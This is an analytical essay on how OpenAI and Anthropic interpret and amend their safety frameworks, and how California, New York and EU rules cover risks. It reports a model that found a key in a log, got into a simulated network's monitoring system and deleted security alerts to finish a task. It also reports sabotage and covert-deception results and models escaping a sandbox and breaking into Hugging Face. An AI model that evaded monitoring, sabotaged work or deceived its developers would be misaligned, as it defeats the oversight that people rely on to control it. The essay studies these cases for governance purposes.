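| Risk-specific safeguard guidelines | Security controls, safeguards against misuse for external deployment, and safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment | No |

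The Midas Project's reading follows the last column, which lists OpenAI's requirements. Two of the three requirements have conditions about external and large-scale internal deployment. OpenAI could have added a condition about autonomy there but didn't.

OpenAI bases its reading on the purpose of the safeguards. The column heading includes the term "risk-specific," and OpenAI picks each safeguard to block a particular route to severe harm. The only route in this row that involves a misaligned model also involves autonomy. If a model can't act alone for long, a safeguard against that route adds little protection.

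A second table, of Research Categories, gives OpenAI some support. OpenAI requires a misalignment report for autonomous models rated High or Critical in any Tracked Category, and this requirement comes from the table's row on long-range autonomy. Because the report is a response to autonomy, the natural reading is that it is due only when a model is both autonomous and rated High or Critical.

But that row already covers every autonomous model with a High rating, including those rated High for cybersecurity. If the cybersecurity row had the same unstated condition, its requirement on misalignment would partly repeat the other table. It would still add a requirement for safeguards that meet the High standard, since the autonomy row requires only a report and leaves deployment rules for later.

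The framework's appendix is a bigger problem for OpenAI. It lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the claims OpenAI can use to defend its safeguards against a misaligned model. On OpenAI's reading, that claim would have almost no use, because OpenAI would need a misalignment case only for models with autonomy, and it couldn't make the claim about those models. On the Midas Project's reading, the claim makes sense, because OpenAI would have to make a case for every model rated High for cybersecurity and could base it on the model's inability to act alone.

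The stricter reading therefore fits the text better. It would have required OpenAI to show in a Safeguards Report that the model lacked autonomy, but not to build new safeguards for a harmless model. On OpenAI's reading, the duty didn't begin until there was evidence that the model had autonomy.

OpenAI partly conceded the point about the text, writing in the system card that it had "recently realized" its wording was ambiguous and could give the impression that the safeguards were always required. It said it had meant to require them only for models that also had long-range autonomy, and promised to make this more explicit in future versions. Nathan Calvin of Encode responded that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous" to him. Ten months later, OpenAI appears not to have published a new version, so the explanation is still in one model's system card.

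### Had OpenAI shown that the model lacked autonomy?

An OpenAI spokesperson told Nolan that the model "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities" in proxy evaluations, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. But OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and no set threshold for it. It had relied on proxies such as TerminalBench, a benchmark of command-line tasks.

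Other results in the card support OpenAI's conclusion. The model solved none of the multistage attack scenarios that the security company Irregular gave it. In Irregular's other tests, it often stopped early, against its instructions, because it had given up or asked for hints. OpenAI's simulated networks also had no defenders to notice and respond to an attack, so success there doesn't show that the model could run a long operation against a real target.

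But some of the evidence points the other way. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model was still making progress on hard cyber tasks after tens of hours and at least 50 million tokens, the small units of text that models process. It isn't clear how much the center's experts directed that work. OpenAI wrote that the network tests suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy." In one of them, the model set off security alerts that prevented it from finishing. It then found a key in a log, used it to get into the monitoring system, deleted the alerts and completed the task. OpenAI fixed the gap, and the model's later attempts failed. The network was simulated, but getting around monitoring is the behavior that the misalignment safeguards are meant to address.

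Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave GPT-5.3-Codex an average sabotage score of 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.75 for GPT-5.2. The tasks were short and Apollo told the model to commit sabotage, so the score measures skill rather than inclination. Apollo also found low but nonzero rates of covert deception. It warned that the gain in skill might reduce confidence in safety arguments that rely mainly on a model's inability to do harm. The argument that a model lacks autonomy is one of these.

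OpenAI also handled uncertainty about the model differently for cybersecurity and autonomy. It treated the model as High for cybersecurity because it couldn't rule that level out. For autonomy, where its tests were weaker, it treated a lack of evidence as enough to avoid the extra safeguards. The two abilities overlap because one way to reach High is to automate a whole cyber operation, which OpenAI wrote that it couldn't rule out. Such an operation might be too short to count as long-range autonomy, or might not need the social engineering (tricking people into helping) that OpenAI includes in its definition. Even so, a company that can't rule out automated cyber operations has trouble confidently ruling out long-range autonomy.

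OpenAI had been monitoring internal use of its coding models for five months, and thought the results showed that GPT-5.3-Codex had little tendency to misbehave. But it reviewed their actions only after they had happened, and acknowledged that this would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal deployment. Under the stricter reading, OpenAI would have needed better monitoring, a different safeguard, or stronger evidence that the model lacked autonomy.

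The dispute produced no official ruling at the time. In February, the California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny an investigation. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied with the law. OpenAI now monitors all internal deployments that use tools, which makes the question less urgent for later models, but version 2 can still be read either way.

### Three wordings of one Anthropic threshold

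OpenAI explained what its existing words meant. Anthropic rewrote the words of its threshold for automated AI research, twice in less than five months.

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, effective February 24, 2026, a model would reach the threshold if it "could compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year." This wording has a fixed baseline and concerns a particular model. But it's hard to test, because nobody can easily separate the model's contribution from those of researchers and a large supply of computing power.

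On April 2, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) replaced this with two alternatives. The company would consider the threshold met in either case:

- Substitution: its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost.
- Acceleration: Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for much of the difference, and that the trend could lead to even faster acceleration.

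Anthropic said the new wording better reflected its intent. It acknowledged "some substantive changes" to the threshold but described the overall revision as mostly clarification.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) introduced the third wording on July 8. The rate of progress now has to be double both the rate expected without AI's help and the fastest rate Anthropic has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. Further acceleration must also seem "likely," rather than only possible, as before.

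Anthropic said it made the change because the old wording could treat steady progress as a dramatic acceleration. This could happen if AI progress would be slowing down without AI tools, and the tools were just keeping it steady. Anthropic wants the threshold to mark the start of recursive self-improvement, where AI helps to build better AI at an ever faster pace.

An invented index of AI capability shows how much the wording matters. In this example, the index rose by 8 points a year from 2018 to 2024. The fastest it has risen over an extended period without much help from AI is 10 points a year, and without AI's help it would now rise by only 5 points a year.

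| Version | Rate it must double | Rate needed to meet the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 8, the average for 2018–2024 | 16 points a year |
| 3.1 | 5, the rate expected now without AI's help | 10 points a year |
| 3.4 | Both 5 and 10, the fastest extended rate without much AI help | 20 points a year |

If the index is rising by 10 points a year, that rate is high enough only under version 3.1. With other figures, the rate could be high enough under version 3.0 but not under version 3.1. Version 3.4 can never be easier to meet than version 3.1, because it keeps version 3.1's comparison and adds another.

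The index is also simpler than Anthropic's measure, in which gains multiply. If a normal year triples both computing power and the efficiency of algorithms, the combined improvement is ninefold. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years, an 81-fold improvement, into one. Anthropic notes that this isn't the same as doubling researchers' productivity, since twice the work doesn't necessarily produce twice the progress.

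The timing of the July change gives reason for suspicion, because Anthropic made the threshold harder to meet when it may have been about to meet it. Anthropic's August Risk Report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. According to Zinner, METR used figures in the private version to calculate a factor of 1.97, and thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by July 15, a week after the change. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking it had not.

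Nothing shows that this was the reason, though, and the stated reason is a good one. Four months later, Anthropic also declared that it had met the stricter version, which is hard to reconcile with an attempt to avoid the threshold.

### How Anthropic met the threshold without a model that did

Anthropic made that declaration in the documents for its share offering. On November 2, it told investors that it might "imminently" meet the threshold, but that it had not designated any current model as exceeding it. It also admitted that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it happened. UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold* reported that Anthropic was considering changing its policy to preserve human control over frontier model development.

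On November 9, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2. In the system card, it wrote that it did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain," and that the model did not seem close to replacing its research staff. The next day, Anthropic amended the filing for an offering that could raise up to $64.4 billion, as Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reported. It removed the sentence about current models and now said it had met the threshold because of "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress."

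Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the card is about one model and the filing is about the direction of Anthropic's research. The policy allows for this, since a doubling that Anthropic only expects is enough to meet the acceleration test. Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* (2026) likewise cautioned that the decision didn't mean AI could already improve itself autonomously.

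Letting expectations count makes sense because benchmark results show how good a model is only after the company has built it, so a company that waits for a clear trend may act many months late. But outsiders can't check a forecast as easily as a test result. The filing doesn't identify the future models or give the amount of acceleration Anthropic expects. METR listed forecasts for future models among the material it couldn't share because of Anthropic's redactions.

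Even the acceleration that has already happened is hard to measure. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* summarizes a METR investigation of Anthropic. METR estimated that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and thought AI probably accounted for most of the increase. METR's Ajeya Cotra concluded that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold, but the range is wide enough that other researchers could reasonably disagree.

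The choice of baseline adds to the problem because it depends partly on what caused the faster progress of 2025. Anthropic was fairly confident in August that factors other than AI had caused it. If so, that faster rate could become part of the baseline under version 3.4, and progress would have to double from there to meet the threshold. If AI caused much of it, the baseline would have to come from an earlier, probably slower period, and the threshold would be easier to meet.

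### Does a trend make a model "highly capable"?

The difference between a model and a trend matters because some of Anthropic's duties depend on having a "highly capable" model. The main one is to get an external review when a Risk Report covering such a model is significantly redacted. In version 3.4, Anthropic defines a model as highly capable "if we conclude that it crosses the threshold for automated AI R&D."

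That definition suits the substitution test, since a model can replace researchers, but it suits the acceleration test less well, because a rate of progress belongs to a series of models. On the narrow reading, no current model has crossed the threshold, so the duty has not begun and would begin only when a Risk Report covers a future model that Anthropic judges to have crossed it.

On the narrow reading, if Anthropic always assesses models one at a time, it could meet the acceleration test year after year without ever having a highly capable model. That would be odd, because Anthropic says it intends the whole threshold, including the acceleration test, to reflect its definition of such models. On a broader reading, the models that produce the acceleration count as highly capable once Anthropic finds that it has met the test. This reading fits the rule's purpose better, but the policy doesn't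 explain how to identify those models.

The problem began with version 3.1. In version 3.0, both the threshold and the definition concerned what "a model" or "it" could do. In April, Anthropic added the acceleration test to the threshold and shortened the definition to a reference to the threshold, but did not explain how a model could meet a test about a trend.

The conditions about highly capable models and redactions still apply to external review of Risk Reports, although a summary of Anthropic's plans at the threshold lists that review without mentioning them. A footnote explains that the summary adds no plans beyond those in the rest of the policy. The promises about competitors in the policy's appendix are clearer in one respect, since the first covers models that Anthropic "will imminently develop." Anthropic could have used the same words for external review.

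The November finding also doesn't clearly start Anthropic's 30-day deadline for publishing an analysis. That deadline applies to riskier models in internal use, and the finding is about expected models and doesn't identify any model already in use. The next regular Risk Report could come as late as February, six months after the August one. Investors therefore learned of the finding from the filing, and Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page by November 12.

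These gaps may not matter much. METR had already reviewed the research section of the August report with access to the unredacted version, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review at any time. Anthropic said it was evaluating what meeting the threshold implied and would publish more. It could settle the question by stating which models it now treats as highly capable, or it could arrange the review either way.

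### The company that wrote the rule also interprets it

In both disputes, the company whose conduct was in question decided what its own rule meant. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group settles unclear questions of coverage, and the company's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms. The group also reviews proposed changes to the framework, but the leadership decides on them unless the board steps in.

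Anthropic separates these powers a little more. Its Responsible Scaling Officer makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation" and proposes policy changes with the chief executive. Changes require board approval and publication, but interpretations require neither. About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside reviewer to check whether it followed its procedures, but not whether its judgments were right.

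The people who interpret a rule may have a strong interest in how it is read. The stricter reading of OpenAI's framework would have required a safeguards case when the company was ready to use and release a new model. Anthropic's incentives in November were more mixed. Telling investors about very fast progress might make the shares more attractive, but it also disclosed a serious risk, and a company can face legal trouble for leaving such risks out of a prospectus.

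When a term in an insurance policy is truly ambiguous, courts often read it against the insurer, because the insurer wrote it and could have made it clearer. The same approach would have decided the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute against OpenAI, which called the wording ambiguous. It would also favor the broader reading of "highly capable." A company could adopt this approach by promising to follow the stricter reading of any unclear rule until it publishes a new one.

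Similar doubts arise when a company sets a new rule for itself. At the end of November, Anthropic announced that it had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, and that it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on improving capabilities. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objected that nobody outside the company had seen the original start date, and that Anthropic alone decides when its preparations are good enough. The 14-day rule also exempts safety work, and Anthropic decides what counts as safety work.

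The criticism is right that outsiders can verify little, but it doesn't show that the delay was meaningless. According to the same post, Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October 26 filing, where a false statement would carry legal risk. The filing also shows that the company chose to delay training before it announced that it had met the threshold.

### Why companies need to be able to amend

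A company that could never change its framework could not correct mistakes in it. Anthropic wrote its first threshold for automated research before it had much experience of AI speeding up its own work, and staff ran into problems when they tried to apply it. If Anthropic had kept version 3.1, it might have had to declare a dramatic acceleration when progress was only holding steady. False alarms like this could make staff and the public take the threshold less seriously when it mattered.

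Amendments can also make a rule stricter or fill a gap. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the Trust the power to request external reviews. OpenAI promised to correct the wording that caused the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute. A clear rule would help both the company and its critics, even if the critics disliked the rule. A company that feared it could never revise a promise might make only vague ones.

These arguments justify changing a rule for future models, but not reinterpreting it for a model already under assessment. The Midas Project argued that if OpenAI's rule was unclear, the company should have clarified it before releasing the model. OpenAI explained the intended meaning in the system card, so outsiders learned of it at the same time as the release it affected.

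Anthropic timed another change better. In March 2025, two months before it released Claude Opus 4, it dropped its promise to define the next safety level's tests in advance because it thought the promise added needless complexity. The change still drew criticism, and Obsolete noted that readers had to open a marked-up copy of the policy to find a discussion of it. But because Anthropic made the change before the release, critics could compare the old promise with the new policy.

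A company could further reduce the suspicion by applying both the old and new versions of a threshold for a while after changing it. It could report whether its next model would have crossed the old threshold, and explain any difference. Anthropic could have assessed its progress in the August report under both the April and July wording, so that readers could see whether the amendment changed the result.

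## Do laws close the gaps that scope clauses leave?

The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaking the law over GPT-5.3-Codex because California requires large AI developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. This duty comes from the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on January 1, 2026. The duty applies to companies that have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will impose similar duties from January 1, 2027. The European Union's Code of Practice goes further than either law.

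All three make companies consider some risks that their voluntary frameworks leave out. They do less to settle how capable a model must be before it needs stronger safeguards, or how much credit those safeguards deserve.

### What California counts as a catastrophe

The enacted text, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk partly by size. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The model must also do one of three things:

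- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user.

OpenAI's voluntary definition of severe harm refers to "thousands" of people and "hundreds of billions" of dollars. If those terms mean at least 2,000 people and $200 billion, California's minimum is 40 times lower for people and 200 times lower for money. An earlier version of the bill, which a California State Assembly committee analyzed, set the minimum at 100 people.

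A lower minimum doesn't make California's definition broader in every respect, as some invented cases show:

| Event | Severe enough for OpenAI's voluntary framework? | Catastrophic risk in California? | Within the EU Code's named risks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a model's expert-level help, one chemical attack kills 300 people | No | Yes | Yes |
| With the same help, 100 separate attacks kill 30 people each | Yes | No, because each incident is too small | Yes |
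| A model acting alone destroys $20 billion of property in a cyberattack | No | Yes | Yes |
| A criminal directs a model in a cyberattack that destroys $300 billion of property | Yes | No, unless the model evades control | Yes |
| A model's persuasion campaign swings a national election | No | No | Yes |

In the fourth and most surprising case, California covers expert help with weapons but not with hacking, so a cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight or escapes someone's control. Much of the misuse that companies try to prevent involves people directing a model, which this definition omits.

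California also excludes information that people can already find, in much the same form, from "a source other than a foundation model." A company can use this exclusion if a textbook contains the same instructions, but not if the only other source is a rival's chatbot. The law is stricter on this point than OpenAI's and Anthropic's marginal-risk clauses.

### Who sets the thresholds?

SB 53 lets companies set their own capability thresholds. A company must describe how it defines them, how it applies safeguards after assessing a model, and how it reviews those safeguards before it releases the model or uses it extensively inside the company. The law doesn't require a no-credit test or limit residual risk. A company could apparently comply with the law by using a rule like xAI's old limit on answers to restricted questions, as long as it published the rule and followed it.

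The law does cover internal use. Companies must describe how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from it, and send summaries of any such assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company chooses. The public can't obtain them through a records request.

New York uses the same definition of catastrophic risk and almost the same list of topics, but the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires a company to describe "in detail" how it handles each topic. The state's new oversight office must agree to any alternative schedule for internal-use summaries. The office can also write rules to implement the law and consider additional reporting requirements, so New York could demand more specific frameworks without passing another act.

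Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Hochul had objected that the original bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity." The final version gives companies a clearer list of topics for their frameworks, but they still decide most of what they promise on each one.

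### How the EU Code treats safeguards

The EU Code's safety chapter gives companies a voluntary way to comply with binding duties under the EU's AI Act. It concerns what the European Commission calls the small number of providers of the most advanced models. The AI Act presumes that a model is one of these if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

Companies that sign must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; cyberattack; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. A risk doesn't have to involve a minimum number of deaths to count, and a signatory can't drop persuasion from its list the way OpenAI did in its voluntary framework.

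The final text, in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the *Safety & Security Chapter*, also includes more requirements for thresholds. For each of the four named risks, a company must define measurable tiers based at least partly on capability, including one that the model hasn't reached. It must explain and justify how it will use the tiers to decide whether risk is acceptable. The company still chooses the tiers, but it has to defend its choice to the European AI Office, which receives the framework without redactions.

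The Code requires closer scrutiny of safeguards than California does. Its definition of a "model" generally includes versions with few or no safeguards, and testers must have adequate access to the version with the fewest safeguards. A company's report on a model must compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when testers have drawn out the model's full abilities. The more the company's decision depends on a safeguard, the more thoroughly it must test that safeguard, including against jailbreaks and retraining.

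The company must then add a safety margin to allow for abilities that improve after testing, tests that missed some of what the model could do, and safeguards that somebody gets around, switches off or subverts.

In the invented red-teaming example above, safeguards earned credit for preventing 32 of the 40 additional deaths a year expected from an unprotected model. If the developer accepts up to 10, the remaining 8 are within its limit. But if the safeguards work 10 percent less well than it thought, the risk is over the limit:

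40 − (0.9 × 32) = 11.2

A company that allowed for this error would have to improve its safeguards before going ahead. The Code doesn't specify the size of the margin or the acceptable number of deaths, so two companies with the same test results could reach different decisions.

The Code lets signatories develop, release or use a model only if they find its risks acceptable, so it also applies to unreleased models. A company must run lighter tests throughout a model's life, but the fixed deadline for a full assessment is before the model goes on the EU market. A model that never leaves the company might therefore not get a full assessment unless the lighter tests or an incident prompt one.

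The Code also has its own marginal-risk discount. A company needn't meet the security commitment for a model that is less capable than one anybody can download. This is sensible if the model is worse at everything, since a thief would gain little by stealing it. The exemption is harder to apply to a model that is weaker overall but better at biology, and the Code doesn't explain how to compare the two.

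### Two documents at each company

Anthropic and OpenAI responded to these rules by writing separate compliance documents. Anthropic was the first major AI company to detail its plans for SB 53 when it released its Frontier Compliance Framework on December 19, 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The framework covers cyberattack, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, sabotage by AI systems, and loss of control. Anthropic describes a tiered system for evaluating models against these risks. The framework therefore includes cyberattack and nuclear weapons, which have no threshold in the company's voluntary policy.

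OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework on May 28 to meet both Californian and European requirements. The document serves as OpenAI's official framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of its framework under the EU Code. It covers more kinds of harm than the voluntary Preparedness Framework, but less of what happens before release:

| | Preparedness Framework, version 2 | Frontier Governance Framework |
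|---|---|---|
| Smallest harm covered | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage from one incident |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research Category | Covered, but the tiers are mainly about biological and chemical threats |
| Manipulation | Left out | Covered, without capability tiers |
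| Unreleased models | Security controls at High; further safeguards for some internal uses and at Critical | Some internal models, for risks from getting around oversight |
| Automatic halt to development | At Critical, until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | None |

The last row matters for a model like Astra. The governance framework's top tier for cyberattack is almost identical to the Critical threshold, but reaching it doesn't automatically stop development. Instead, OpenAI assesses whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If the company ignored the halt that its voluntary framework requires, California might have no direct way to penalize it.

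This supports the suspicion that a company with two documents puts its most demanding promises in the one where breaking them has no legal consequences. If someone made the GPT-5.3-Codex complaint about a model released today, OpenAI could answer that the disputed rule isn't in the document it uses to comply with SB 53.

That answer might not succeed. California defines a frontier AI framework by what it does, as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risks, and the Preparedness Framework fits that description. OpenAI also writes that the two documents "together describe" its practices, and refers readers to the voluntary one for more detail on its deployment decisions. A court could decide that OpenAI has to follow both documents or only the designated one.

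SB 53 can also affect voluntary policies indirectly. It bans materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, unless the company made them in good faith and had reasonable grounds. A company could therefore face a penalty for claiming to follow its voluntary policy while secretly ignoring it, but probably not for openly dropping a promise.

The companies' explanation is that laws set a minimum and voluntary policies should be free to go beyond it. Anthropic wants its Responsible Scaling Policy to reflect what it thinks best practice should be, even where that "otherwise differs" from legal requirements. OpenAI notes that its Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently from the law and doesn't depend on legal computing thresholds, so the framework can cover a dangerous model that took relatively little computation to train. Separate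 documents also let a company try an ambitious safety rule without risking a fine if the rule proves unworkable.

Those are good reasons for the voluntary policy to be wider than the binding one, but they don't explain why OpenAI's binding framework is narrower on internal use. California's law requires a company to describe how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use in general, and mentions models that get around oversight only as one example. OpenAI limits its coverage of internal models to that example, which leaves out other risks, such as an employee using an unreleased model to help make a weapon. OpenAI could argue that the law only requires it to describe its approach, which it has done. The Attorney General could reply that the framework has to apply to the company's frontier models, whether or not it has released them.

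A similar question arises about manipulation under the EU Code. The Code requires measurable tiers for each of the four risks it names, including this one, but OpenAI calls its work on manipulation exploratory and publishes no tiers for it. The version of its framework that OpenAI gives the AI Office may include tiers that the public summary leaves out. If it doesn't, OpenAI appears to fall short of the Code on this point.

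### Does the law reward vague promises?

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 partly because it would make companies accountable for the commitments in their frameworks. But the law may discourage companies from making precise commitments, since they can only break commitments they have made.

Suppose two companies each use a new model internally for 45 days before assessing its risks. The first had promised to assess it within 30 days, and the second had promised to assess internal models "as appropriate." Their conduct is equally risky, but only the first has clearly broken its framework. Its lawyers might therefore advise it to adopt the second company's vaguer wording.

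It could do so easily, because SB 53 lets a company change its framework without anyone's approval if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic argued in December 2025 that the law would stop companies from quietly abandoning their commitments. Two months later, it openly rewrote its voluntary policy and loosened several of its commitments. SB 53 would have allowed a similar rewrite of the binding framework.

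The small size of the fines weakens this criticism. California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue for any company that the law covers in full. New York can fine up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Fines of this size probably wouldn't lead a company to rewrite its whole framework, but they also might not be enough to make it keep an expensive promise. Bad publicity and the risk of investor lawsuits may matter more, and both give companies a reason to be careful about what they promise.

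OpenAI was already using vague wording in April 2025, when it promised to "sufficiently minimize" risk. California enacted SB 53 five months later, so the law can't have caused that choice, but it may still give companies a reason not to become more precise.

Another reply is that detailed legal thresholds would have become outdated. Many of the tests that companies relied on in 2025 are no longer adequate for current models, and a law written around them might now require useless work. Anthropic praised SB 53 for leaving companies flexibility in how they carry out their safety measures. The risk of outdated tests is a strong argument against putting test scores in a statute, but a law could still require companies to state their baseline, test without safeguards or explain how much risk they accept.

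The EU Code shows that a law can require companies to justify their choices without prescribing every choice. A signatory that promised only to assess models "as appropriate" would still have to define measurable tiers and justify its safety margin. The Code also directs readers to interpret its rules in light of their purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk, so a company would have trouble using an ambiguity to avoid an assessment. New York's requirement of detail could have a similar effect, depending on the rules the new office writes.

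A common template can also make gaps easier to see. METR (2025) released an example framework drawn mainly from the EU Code, with placeholders for each company to fill in. METR doesn't present it as ideal, but a reader could compare a company's document with it and quickly find a missing section.

### Enforcement so far

There is little public evidence about how regulators will use these powers. Only California's Attorney General can seek penalties under SB 53, and the GPT-5.3-Codex complaint, probably the best-known test of that law, produced no official ruling at the time. New York's law isn't yet in force.

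Much of the information that regulators receive will also stay confidential. The Office of Emergency Services must publish annual reports on safety incidents from January 2027, but only in anonymized and aggregated form. The version of SB 53 described in the California committee's analysis required audits, starting in 2030, of whether companies followed their own safety protocols, but lawmakers removed that requirement before they passed the bill. New York's final law doesn't require third-party audits either, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Regulators in both states will therefore depend heavily on what companies and their employees report.

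Even a serious event may not have to be reported. California's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or catastrophic harm. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. No injuries were reported when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and escaping a sandbox doesn't necessarily involve deceiving anyone, so OpenAI may have had no duty to report the breach to California. The EU Code covers such cases more clearly, because signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved.

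### Proposals for earlier checks

SB 53 requires a public report on a model by the time of its release. OpenAI's September 2026 proposal for safety cases would apply earlier, during training, so a regulator could ask about containment and monitoring while there was still time to stop the run. But the proposal would need a standard for rejecting a safety case, because a company that only had to write one could file a weak argument and continue training.

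Anthropic has proposed a federal system that would include catastrophic-risk testing and licenses for the organizations that evaluate models. In 2025 it had mainly asked Congress to require transparency. Licensing could reduce companies' control over how their own thresholds and safeguards are judged, provided they couldn't pick the most lenient evaluator.

Anthropic also argues that Congress should override state laws only if federal rules are at least as strong as the strongest measures in its proposal, and only on the matters those rules cover. Otherwise, a weak federal law could remove California's duties without replacing them, because SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

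From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year which models and developers the state's law should cover. The department doesn't have to consider whether the law's definition of catastrophic risk is too narrow, so the law could continue to omit human-directed cyberattacks. OpenAI's newer proposal covers only training that uses reinforcement learning, and the testing in Anthropic's would apply only to "covered models," so Congress would have to write another scope clause.

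## How can a scope clause hide remaining risk?

Every scope clause leaves some risk out of the assessment, whether a company or a legislature writes it. The risk that remains after a company adds safeguards therefore has two parts:

total remaining risk = residual risk inside the scope + all risk outside it

A company that assessed only the risks in scope can report only how much of those risks remains. If it then writes that the remaining risk is low, readers may think it means the total risk. This can happen even when the claim is correct and the scope clause is in the same document, and anyone who repeats the claim elsewhere will probably omit the clause.

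### A 90 percent reduction that is really 65 percent

Suppose a model without safeguards poses 55 units of risk, where a unit could be one expected death a year. The company's framework covers pathways that account for 40 of these units and excludes pathways that account for the other 15. The company then adds safeguards that work only on the covered pathways.

| | Before safeguards | After safeguards | Reduction |
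|---|---|---|---|
| Covered pathways | 40 | 4 | 90% |
| Excluded pathways | 15 | 15 | None |
| Total | 55 | 19 | 65% |

The company can truthfully report that it cut the risk it assessed by 90 percent, but the public's risk has fallen by only about 65 percent. The excluded pathways made up 27 percent of the total risk at the start and now make up 79 percent, so the omission matters more as the safeguards improve. If the company later cut the covered risk from 4 units to 2, it could announce that it had halved the remaining risk, even though the total had fallen only from 19 units to 17.

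The excluded risk might also grow, because attackers who find one route blocked may try another. If 5 of the 36 units of risk that the safeguards removed came back through excluded pathways, the total would be 24 units and the real reduction about 56 percent.

### How risk drops out of the total

A company can use a scope clause to leave out a pathway deliberately, or it can leave one out because nobody thought of it. Anthropic seems to have overlooked one in its first Risk Report, in February 2026. Contractors converse with Anthropic's models on its human feedback platforms, and from May 2025 to April 2026 the filters against biological weapons did not run on that traffic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). About 50,000 people had access, and they generated some 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors vetted these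 people, and many of the vendors could not have screened out even the less skilled attackers that Anthropic worries about.

In August, Anthropic acknowledged that the February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface." It now rates the risk its models posed in February as low, up from the very low rating it published at the time.

Anthropic found little sign of harm. It had a model search everything the contractors had written, which flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and planned red-teaming had produced another 378. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic still concluded that other gaps it doesn't know about were now more likely. That is the right conclusion, because eleven months without an attack doesn't show that the gap was safe.

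Excluding a type of attacker is harder for a reader to notice, because the pathway stays on the list. Suppose 5 of the 15 excluded units come from employees stealing the model's weights. A company that covers theft but excludes well-placed insiders, as Anthropic did in 2025, can report that it has assessed theft, and readers will assume those 5 units are included.

Anthropic similarly limited the scope of its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, which excludes threats where deliberate harm by humans is central. The introduction states this limit, and a report on sabotage by AI needs some such limit. But that report and an assessment of misuse by outsiders could both miss an employee who secretly trained a model to sabotage the company's work. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August closes at least part of this gap by arguing separately that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment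 is low.

A company can also count a safeguard in one part of its assessment and exclude the safeguard's failure in another. Suppose a filter accounts for 20 of the 36 units of credit in the example, on the assumption that it is always running. In fact, a faulty setting turns it off for a fifth of the traffic that matters, so 4 units come back:

0.2 × 20 = 4

If the weapons section assumes the filter is in place and the security section covers only theft, those 4 units appear in neither. The covered risk is then 8 units, the total is 23, and the real reduction is 58 percent. In this case the company's figure for covered risk is wrong, whereas in the other cases it is correct but incomplete.

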